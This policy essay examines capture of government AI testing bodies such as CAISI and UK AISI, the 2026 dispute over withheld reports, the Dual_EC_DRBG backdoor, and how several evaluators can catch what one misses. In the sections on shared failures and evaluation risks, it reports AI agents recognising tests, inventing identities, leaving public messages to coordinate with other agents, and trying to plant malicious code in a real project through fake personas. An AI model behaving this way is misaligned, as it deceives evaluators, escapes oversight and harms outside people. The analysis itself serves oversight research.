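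Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture as regulation that "consistently or repeatedly" favours the industry over the public, a definition quoted in part in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* One lenient decision is therefore not enough to show capture. A critic also needs some measure of the public interest, and Carpenter suggested in ProMarket using the aims of the laws that Congress has passed. Finally, the critic has to show that the industry caused the result. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, which suited existing stations, and later writers blamed the stations' influence. But Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper pressure, and listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

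This standard is hard to apply to the American testing centre, because no statute defines its job. Critics have to rely instead on documents such as the AI Action Plan, in which the Trump administration told the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate".

Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Capture is strong if the public benefit of a regulator's work, minus its cost and the loss from capture, falls below the smallest net benefit that justifies keeping the regulator. Otherwise it is weak. If the benefit is 100, the cost 30 and the minimum zero, capture has to destroy more than 70 before the public would be better off without the regulator. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. But a testing body might reach that point sooner than most regulators, because a false all-clear can persuade customers and other governments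 to relax their own checks.

### Reliance on industry and direction by politicians

Regulators of complicated industries need information that only the industry has. Moss and Carpenter summarise work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who showed that this dependence can make decisions seem to favour companies even when the regulator is doing its best for the public. The result can still be better than a ban or no regulation. UK AISI seems to have relied on industry in this way when it used OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold to interpret the Zero Energy results.

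Reliance on developers can turn into what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which regulators absorb an industry's outlook until they sincerely believe that helping it serves the public. This could easily happen in AI, where testers and developers come from the same small group of specialists. One practical sign that an evaluator has stayed independent is that it reruns some of the developer tests it relies on and sometimes rejects the results.

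Political direction is different because an elected government is entitled to give its agencies orders. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees at the American mine safety agency measurably changed its enforcement, in addition to the influence of the mining industry. Some voters may have wanted that change. A president can reasonably tell a testing centre to look at cyberattacks before biology. Political direction becomes capture when officials change findings for political reasons, or suppress findings that the centre's public task requires it to report.

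Industry can also work through politicians. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a columnist called the Minerals Management Service a rubber stamp for BP. Christopher Carrigan found that voters and legislators had also pushed the agency in the industry's favour and given it aims that may have been incompatible. Replacing the agency's staff would not have solved either problem.

### How someone could gain influence over an AI evaluator

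Voluntary access is probably a developer's easiest means of influence over a state evaluator. Suppose the evaluator gets a worrying but ambiguous result and expects that a harsh report would lead the developer to end their testing agreement. The evaluator might then be unable to test the developer's next six models. Even a tester who cared only about safety might soften the wording, without any threat from the developer.

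Staff who move between evaluators and developers are another source of influence. Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety, once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Hiring such people is the quickest way to get testers who know how to elicit a model's abilities. But they may judge former colleagues leniently, and a tester who hopes to join a developer has a reason to avoid annoying the company. Company ties can also expose an official to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director. Transformer reported that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

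Developers also supply tools. An evaluator may use a developer's models to grade answers or read transcripts, as METR did at OpenAI. If the tests run on the developer's servers, the developer may learn the questions.

Fees currently matter less because taxpayers fund CAISI and UK AISI. A government could charge developers for tests, as the US Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies for reviews. It would need to set the fee by law so that a developer couldn't drop or reward its tester, as it can with a private auditor.

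Finally, whoever controls publication can hide a finding without altering it. OpenAI had this power over parts of METR's report. In a state evaluator, senior officials usually have it, and the 2026 dispute over CAISI was largely about how they used it.

### What happened at CAISSI in 2026

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told the centre, then called CAISI, to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while they implemented Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was reportedly among the officials who gave the order, amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would apparently keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House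 spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the order, telling the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The pause was narrower than some later accounts suggest. The list of publications on the website of NIST, the centre's parent, shows that the centre continued to publish some research, although AP described it in November as having stopped. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) followed six days later. Later entries concern GLM-5.3, preparing for incidents during training and testing, and the draft on uplift.

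All the model reports published after the order are about Chinese models, but so were nearly all the earlier ones on the list. The exception, a joint pre-release test with UK AISI, dates from the Biden administration. Nobody outside government knows what the centre had planned to publish, so the order may have blocked reports on American models, or it may have blocked very little. The text of the Kimi K3 report mentions the leading American models only as an unnamed group, which reached step 28.5 of The Last Ones on average, while Kimi K3 reached step 17.

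American developers get private tests while their Chinese rivals get public ones. A critic could call this favouritism, but Carpenter and Moss would want more evidence. Anyone can publish tests of an open Chinese model, whereas the centre sees unreleased American models under agreements that may limit what it discloses. OpenAI had also called for a stronger centre the week before the *Journal*'s story, which makes it less likely that the company wanted the centre silenced. The reporting is more consistent with a struggle within the administration, where some officials thought the executive order was giving a new group the work that the centre already did.

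Senator Ted Budd, a member of the president's party, raised the missing reports in a letter of 30 June, before the congressional questions that AP dates to August. He asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the centre publish as far as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd argued that the centre's public work had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and he wanted it to work alongside the NSA.

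On 3 August five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) asked which agencies evaluate models and by what standards, whether outside experts could take part in benchmarking, and how a company could contest a decision. They did not mention the halted reports. Ten days later Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to justify the block on publishing, the changes of director and the removal of web pages about testing agreements. He also complained that the centre no longer reported whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, which the AI Action Plan had directed it to study. Khanna's letter is not independent evidence of what happened, because he relied on press reports and described Chris Fall's departure as a resignation in one place and an ousting in another.

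Reports about who oversees the centre appeared in the autumn. Reuters, citing The Information, reported a senior Commerce official's account that, about six months before October, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre. The three officials due to move to the White House would report to them. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, an AP story carried by ABC News said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

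The evidence for these claims varies a good deal:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Two directors left between April and July, and the centre still had no permanent one in November | Undisputed |
| The Commerce Department removed web pages about testing agreements in May | Transformer's report; the pages had been public |
| Officials ordered a pause in public model reports | Unnamed sources |
| Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre | An unnamed senior Commerce official |
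| Three senior officials would move to the White House | An unnamed White House official |
| Officials asked staff to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |
| Somebody altered a finding | No known case |

None of these accounts identifies an altered finding. That is only mildly reassuring, because an outsider can't check an unpublished report for changes.

Critics told AP they feared that officials might alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that moving closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about prominence, because independent testing is of little use if officials ignore the findings. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government's export controls took it offline in June, but the test results apparently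 had little influence on the decision.

Britain also shows that an evaluator can be close to political leaders and still publish its findings. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute published its Zero Energy results in detail. The American centre has gained some access to the White House but has less freedom to publish, so the public has to trust officials to act on bad results in private.

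The centre has $10 million from Congress and a two-year loan of $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, according to Transformer. That gives it about $15 million for 2026, a third of it from a fund whose awards the executive branch decides. More money of this kind would help the centre hire but make it more dependent on the White House.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST has let another agency shape its technical work before, with bad results. In 2006 it published a standard with four methods for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

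The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a set of points that follow special rules for addition. It also keeps a secret number, *s*, and repeats two steps:

1. It multiplies *P* by *s* and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as the new *s*.
2. It multiplies *Q* by the new *s* and outputs the horizontal coordinate of that point, minus 16 bits.

An eavesdropper who sees the output can recover the point *sQ* by trying all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. This is normally useless, because working back from *sQ* to *s* would take far too long. But suppose whoever chose the points knew a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* gives *sP*, whose horizontal coordinate is the generator's next secret number. An eavesdropper who knew *d* could then predict everything the generator produced afterwards, including encryption keys.

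Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, demonstrated this at a conference in August 2007. They could show that a suitable *d* existed, but could not show that anyone knew it, and they accused nobody. NIST left the method in the standard.

In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had become the standard's sole editor and had worked to weaken encryption. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator, six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. It dropped the method from a draft in April 2014 and published the revised standard in June 2015, nearly eight years after the talk. Meanwhile, intruders had secretly replaced the *Q* in firewalls made by the network company Juniper with one of their own. This became known at the end of 2015.

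A panel of outside experts reviewed NIST's work in 2014 and recommended hiring more cryptographers, so that NIST could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST adopted a written procedure for developing cryptographic standards, with an emphasis on openness and public comment.

No industry captured NIST, so Stigler's theory doesn't explain this case well. NIST had good reason to consult the NSA, which employed far more cryptographers, but that reliance gave the NSA a chance to mislead it. A better-staffed agency could just as easily mislead an AI testing centre that lacks its own biologists or hackers.

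### Which safeguards would help

Moss and Carpenter think ordinary safeguards, such as courts, the press and public comment, prevent more capture than people assume. Several of these hardly apply to American AI testing now. Executive Order 14409 gives developers no rights they can enforce in court, and The Information reported that the government has refused to release the testing framework. Preventing capture would therefore depend mostly on more specific protections.

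A legal duty to publish would probably have made the most difference in 2026. Congress could require a short public summary of every completed evaluation by a fixed date, giving the model's name, the dangers tested, the overall result and any work left undone. Officials could remove sensitive details, but would have to give written reasons and send the full version to Congress. They could then no longer stop the reports with a private instruction. The duty would also make it harder for a developer to keep a result quiet. However, staff who expect to publish might write more blandly.

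Mandatory access, which the EU already has, would remove a developer's power to withhold its next model. However, it would not prevent political control of the evaluator and could make that control more dangerous. An administration that disliked a particular company could order its evaluator to demand that company's models and test them more harshly than anyone else's. A law that compels access should therefore also require the evaluator to apply the same published triggers to every developer.

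A fixed term for the director might have discouraged the rapid dismissal of Burns. But a fixed term protects a director only if the law limits the reasons for dismissal and the courts uphold those limits. It also would not have prevented a resignation like Fall's.

Recording dissent takes little effort and works even for classified tests. Any tester who disagreed with the final judgement could attach their reasons to the file, and nobody could remove them. FAA managers overruled their own experts after Boeing objected, and such a record would have helped later investigators. Kwak suggests institutional devil's advocates, which goes a little further by making disagreement part of somebody's job. At an AI evaluator, that person could look for reasons why a reassuring result was wrong. Neither measure helps much unless someone outside management reads the objections.

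Inspectors general, the official watchdogs inside American departments, could check on a state evaluator, and they can examine secret files. But their investigations usually come after the damage is done, and they are open to political pressure themselves, since President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before taking a job with a company they oversaw, are harder to recommend. A long ban on joining developers would reduce the temptation to please them, but it would put off the specialists governments already struggle to hire. Keeping new recruits away from their former employer's models for a year or two would be less disruptive. If six developers submitted equal numbers of models, a recruit from one of them could still test five-sixths of the models.

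Congress could also change the centre's place in government. The Tobin Project's *Preventing Capture* describes a design with an autonomous budget, an advisory board and annual reports to Congress. Transformer reported that some legislators had discussed moving the American centre to another department, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. Moving it might reduce one conflict of interest, but the president directs the other departments too. The House bill would give the centre a firmer legal basis, but the centre might still have to keep its findings confidential.

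### Why capture costs more with a sole assessor

Shumow and Ferguson could expose the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG without clearance, permission or cooperation from the NSA, because NIST had published the whole method. To show that an unreleased AI model had wrongly been declared safe, an outsider would need the model, the test questions and the transcripts. A sole assessor may be the only body besides the developer that has all three, and the developer has no reason to complain about a verdict that its model is safe.

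Capturing a sole assessor is therefore more useful and easier to hide than capturing one of several. A false result with an even chance of exposure each year would last two years on average, while one with a one-in-twenty chance would last twenty years, far longer than most models stay in use. On the usual reading of the executive order, the NSA's position comes close to this because its threshold is classified.

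CAISI is in a different position because UK AISI tests many of the same American models. Transformer noted that the documents accompanying GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This doesn't prove that CAISI found nothing or that anyone suppressed its work, since it may have reported privately. But the difference gives Congress something specific to ask about, which it wouldn't have had without the British tests.

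Where secrecy does require a single tester, Congress could at least give someone else access to the evidence. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress rather than the president, could hold copies of the transcripts and compare a sample with the tester's conclusions. Its staff would need clearances and technical help. They could find out if an official had changed a result or ignored an objection, but they would miss any dangerous ability that the original tests had failed to elicit.

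## Do several evaluators catch what one would miss?

A second evaluator running its own tests might find an ability that the first never drew out, provided the two don't make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of a second evaluator

Nobody has measured how often AI evaluators miss a dangerous capability, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose two evaluators each miss a dangerous capability 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

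Engineers who install backup pumps don't usually count on that kind of independence, because a single flood can knock out both pumps. They call this a common-cause failure, and a simple way to allow for it is the beta-factor model. Let *p* be how often each evaluator misses a danger, and *β* (beta) the share of those misses that come from a weakness the evaluators have in common. The chance that both miss the danger is then roughly:

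*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

If half of the misses are shared, the chance that both evaluators miss the danger is 0.5 × 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.2)² = 11%. The first term is the 10% of cases in which the common weakness defeats both evaluators. Each evaluator also has a 10% chance of missing the danger for reasons of its own, and the second term is the 1% of cases in which both do.

A third evaluator with the same weakness can reduce only that last 1%, which brings the total to 10.1%. If the government kept two evaluators and cut the shared part of their misses from a half to a tenth, the total would fall to about 5%. The government would therefore often do better to spend the money for a third evaluator on making the first two more different.

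Adding evaluators also adds false alarms. If each evaluator wrongly objects to a safe model 10% of the time, independently, and either of two can hold up a release, the share of safe models wrongly held rises to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Suppose 10 in every 100 models are dangerous, and a single evaluator misses two of them and wrongly holds nine safe models. Two evaluators with half of their misses in common would miss about one and wrongly hold 17. The second evaluator therefore adds about eight false holds for each extra dangerous model caught, which is worthwhile if the holds are short and the dangers are grave.

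### Why AI evaluators fail together

Evaluators often use the same benchmarks and software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted UK AISI's tools, and that Britain often helped other countries set up their own institutes. Sharing tools saves a lot of work, but a fault in a shared test affects everyone who uses it.

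*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two such faults that government testers from nine participants in an international network found in Intercode, a public set of hacking exercises. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent tried to download a file that its test environment couldn't reach, and both models tested failed all ten times. Any institute that ran the same tasks in the same way would have recorded the same misleading failures.

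Developers can also cause evaluators to fail in the same way. If a developer gives every evaluator black-box access for the same few days, none of them can find abilities that appear only after further training. Evaluators who have to use the public version of a model are worse off. Charnock and colleagues point out that its safeguards can hide the model's capabilities and that usage limits may allow too few runs for a reliable result. If the developer describes the model incorrectly, every evaluator who relies on that description may test for the wrong things.

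Some models recognise that they are being tested. Seah and colleagues noticed this at least twice with one model and five times with another in the English-language tasks. One agent invented an identity and used it to apply for a social security number, then described what it had done as an exercise. That agent still acted harmfully, but a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would mislead every evaluator whose tests looked artificial.

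AI graders are another common weakness. In the same exercise, two AI judges disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. When a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, both AI judges classed the request as harmless, so replacing one with the other would not have helped.

Agents in separate tests may help one another. When UK AISI ran a cyber test with open internet access in July 2026, an agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found its instructions and used them, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). If two institutes tested the same model on the open internet, one institute's agents might find notes left by the other's, and the two results would then not be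 independent.

Evaluators come from a small field, and people who learned elicitation from the same colleagues will tend to try the same tricks and worry about the same threats. A government could reduce this overlap by choosing a second team with a different background, such as working virologists or people who have investigated real computer crime.

### What happened when several bodies tested the same model

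The clearest comparison dates from late 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their scores on two public benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of reading comprehension:

| | Singapore | UK | US |
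|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, at first | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Mathematics, after joint debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

All three teams showed the model eight worked examples before each mathematics question, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. When the teams compared code and transcripts, they found that the gap in their scores came from how their software extracted the answers and how much room it gave the model to reason. Without the other two results, Singapore would have had little reason to suspect that its score was more than six points too low.

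The gap in reading comprehension came from differences in prompting, not a bug. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompts, while the others gave basic instructions. If a score of 80 had been the threshold for a dangerous ability, only the American team would have detected it.

The teams met every week, so their work was not fully independent, but they ran their own tests before comparing results. The exercise is good evidence that a second evaluator can catch measurement errors and weak elicitation. It is much weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities, because the benchmarks were easy and harmless, and anyone could download the model.

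The later exercises had more participants but less repetition. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The next exercise, published in July 2025, uncovered the Intercode faults. It had one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on hacking, and the United States did not take part.

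Singapore ran the main tests for fraud and leaks, once for each model and language, while the other institutes mostly translated tasks and graded the answers. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grades for the English tasks. The organisers hid the AI judges' verdicts from the human graders to avoid influencing them. Graders sometimes disagreed about whether the same transcript showed any harm. The exercise therefore produced several independent opinions on a single main set of answers.

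UK AISI led the hacking strand, and the EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah and colleagues found that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, but warned that this might not hold for more capable models. UK AISI later got much better results from stronger models on The Last Ones by allowing 100 million tokens. If every institute had adopted the lower limit as good practice, they could all have underestimated the newer models.

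A long list of contributors does not guarantee careful checking either. The report on this exercise has about 70 contributors, but its list of key findings swaps two models' results. The detailed results show that Model E got worse at high randomness settings while Model F changed little.

The joint American and British test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was closer to a real dangerous-capability evaluation. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI published pooled results, so outsiders cannot tell which institute ran which test, or whether either found something the other missed. UK AISI planned to test the model again, in the same way as other open models, once its weights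 were public.

The single success on The Last Ones shows how much chance matters. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, an evaluator who makes ten attempts will see no success about 35% of the time. With two evaluators making ten attempts each, the chance that neither sees a success falls to 12%. But one evaluator making 20 attempts would do equally well. Governments need another institute to try things that the first team didn't think of, rather than just to repeat the same test more often.

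Developers' system cards, the documents they publish about new models, sometimes name several outside evaluators. Apollo Research and UK AISI both tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example. But evaluators often specialise, so they may not be checking each other's work. If one looks for deception, another tests hacking and a third tests biology, each danger has only one outside evaluator, and the chance of a miss in the example stays at 20%. The cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable include no American findings, but this doesn't show that the British caught something the Americans missed, because the two may have tested for different things.

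None of these cases involved two bodies separately testing the same unreleased model for the same danger and publishing both results. Governments could get better evidence fairly cheaply by giving two teams the same open model and the same question, such as whether the model can break into a certain kind of network, and keeping the teams apart until both had filed their results. Repeating this with a dozen models would give a rough estimate of how many misses the teams share.

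### Who decides when evaluators disagree

A government that uses more than one evaluator needs a rule for conflicting results. The table continues the earlier illustration, on the assumption that false alarms are independent.

| Rule | Dangers missed, if misses are independent | Dangers missed, if half are shared | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Either of two can object | 4% | 11% | 19% |
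| Any of three can object | 0.8% | 10.1% | 27% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 12.8% | 3% |

If half of the misses are shared, a majority vote among three evaluators misses only slightly more dangers than letting any one of them object, and it delays far fewer safe models. But this calculation gives every verdict the same weight, which is wrong for most tests of capability. If one team has a transcript of a model breaking into a network, two other teams' failure to make it do so doesn't show that it can't. A majority vote among the three institutes that tested Llama's reading would have thrown out the result from the best elicitation.

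Taking the majority view makes more sense for questions of judgement. The graders in the 2025 exercise, for instance, had to decide whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. More elicitation would not answer that, and a panel's view is probably more reliable than one person's.

For capabilities, it would be better to let any evaluator object but make the objection easy to check. The evaluator would hand over its transcripts, and another team would try to reproduce the result and look for signs that the model had cheated. This should take much less time than a full evaluation, because the second team would know what to try. If a hold lasted ten days, raising the rate of false holds from 10% to 19% would add less than a day to the average wait for a safe model.

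Someone still has to decide when the teams can't agree. A named official can give one strong result more weight than two weak ones, which a vote can't do, and the public knows whom to blame. The official might ignore an inconvenient objection, but publishing the reasons for the decision makes that harder. If the evidence is secret, the official could send those reasons to a legislative committee, along with the objecting evaluator's own statement.

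None of these rules works if the developer chooses which results count. Suppose a developer can hire three evaluators and show the regulator only the most favourable report. If each evaluator independently misses a danger 20% of the time, the chance that at least one clears a dangerous model is 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. With a single evaluator it would be 20%, so the extra evaluators make the public less safe.

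Developers could do this even if every evaluator were honest. One remedy is to register every evaluation with the regulator before it starts and to send the regulator every result, including results from evaluations the developer ends early. The American, British and Singaporean institutes discussed registering experiments in advance after their 2024 exercise, although they wanted to make results easier to compare. A regulator could also assign the evaluators itself, as in the clearinghouse proposal. Registration is harder to enforce across borders, because a developer that expects trouble from one country's institute can choose not to send it the model.

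### What another evaluator costs in security

Each additional evaluator gives thieves another target. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. They think developers can manage these risks, but the safeguards take up developers' staff time.

The earlier 2% yearly risk of a leak at each evaluator allows a rough comparison. Suppose 24 models come out each year, two of them are dangerous, and half of all misses are shared.

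| Change | Extra dangers caught a year | Extra chance of a leak a year |
|---|---|---|
| From one evaluator to two | 0.18 | 2 percentage points |
| From two evaluators to three | 0.018 | 2 percentage points |

The second evaluator is worth having unless a leak would be about nine times as bad as a missed danger. The third catches one extra danger about every 55 years, and is worth having only if a missed danger would be at least slightly worse than a leak. A third evaluator with truly different methods would do better. The inputs are invented, but in any calculation of this kind a few dissimilar evaluators will come out better than many similar ones, because each added evaluator increases the risk of a leak and similar evaluators miss many of the same dangers.

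Evaluations can also harm outsiders directly. In the British test of July 2026, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the person in charge, who refused to accept it. The institute found no evidence of lasting harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close.

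The testers had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and allowed internet access, which the institute describes as common practice in frontier evaluations. A second evaluator that followed the same practice would have taken the same risk. Shepparton News reported that OpenAI disclosed a separate incident that August, in which Irregular, an outside testing company, had made a configuration error.

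UK AISI has since tightened internet access and begun to monitor tests as they run. Both changes are sensible, but limiting access makes the tests less like a real attack, because a real attacker has the whole internet. If every evaluator set the same limits, they might all miss abilities that depend on open access. One team could use a closed copy of parts of the internet while another allowed live access to a short list of sites, so their tests would have different gaps.

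### When an evaluator has to stop

Having more than one evaluator also helps if one of them has to stop work. UK AISI had two unrelated interruptions in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 28 July it halted the cyber tests in which the agents had misbehaved, and it then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work that week.

By then, the White House had intervened. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy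 for every new frontier model. According to a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to ensure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) named the American centre as a partner, and in November UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but developers now release models so often that it affected three of them. Britain could not insist on access, because UK AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share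 a model.

A government can prepare for such interruptions. A workable plan might look like this:

1. For each danger, it names a substitute evaluator and agrees the contract, clearances and access in advance. The substitute should not depend on the same funding, servers or political leaders as the main evaluator.
2. It keeps copies of the tests, instructions and past results somewhere the substitute can reach them.
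3. Twice a year, the substitute tests a model that the main evaluator has already tested. A large gap between the results shows that one of them needs to improve.
4. If the main evaluator can't start within, say, five working days of receiving a model, the substitute takes over automatically. Nobody has to admit to a crisis first.
5. If neither can test for a danger before release, the government says so publicly and tests the model as soon as it can.

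The substitute can take over more easily if it uses the same tests as the main evaluator, but then it will also have the same blind spots. The two could share testing software and a reporting format, which makes handovers quick, while each writes its own questions and develops its own elicitation methods. The 2024 exercise used two evaluation platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, partly to learn how to make such toolkits work together.

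A foreign institute is a tempting substitute, especially for a small country that could never build something like Zero Energy. It already has staff and tests, and it is hard to accuse its government of favouring another country's developers. Politicians who might interfere with the evaluator at home also have no control over a foreign one. Americans could still read British results on American models while the American centre was losing directors and publishing less.

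But a foreign institute has its own government and priorities. It may not be allowed to see the secrets behind a nuclear or cyber test, or to share everything it finds. It may also be busy, because a model that worries one government will probably worry others in the same week. Britain's experience shows that a third country can also cut off the supply of models. As long as most frontier developers are American, a government that relies on UK AISI also relies on the US government. Such a government should keep enough staff of its own to test a model after release, when it no longer needs anyone's permission.

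Written agreements would make this kind of reliance safer. They could set out how quickly the partner has to respond, whose models come first when both governments need a test, and how much notice each must give before withdrawing. The international network of institutes could be a suitable place to negotiate them. But its members narrowed its focus to the science of measurement and evaluation at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

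Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a far more binding arrangement, in which an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities would monitor national systems for regulating frontier AI. Countries without an approved system could not import the most advanced chips, which would give governments a strong reason to keep their testing up to standard. The arrangement would do less to stop the United States from withholding models, because many leading developers and chip designers are American and Washington would have to agree to limit its own freedom. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, so for now a government needs a substitute it can use without a treaty.
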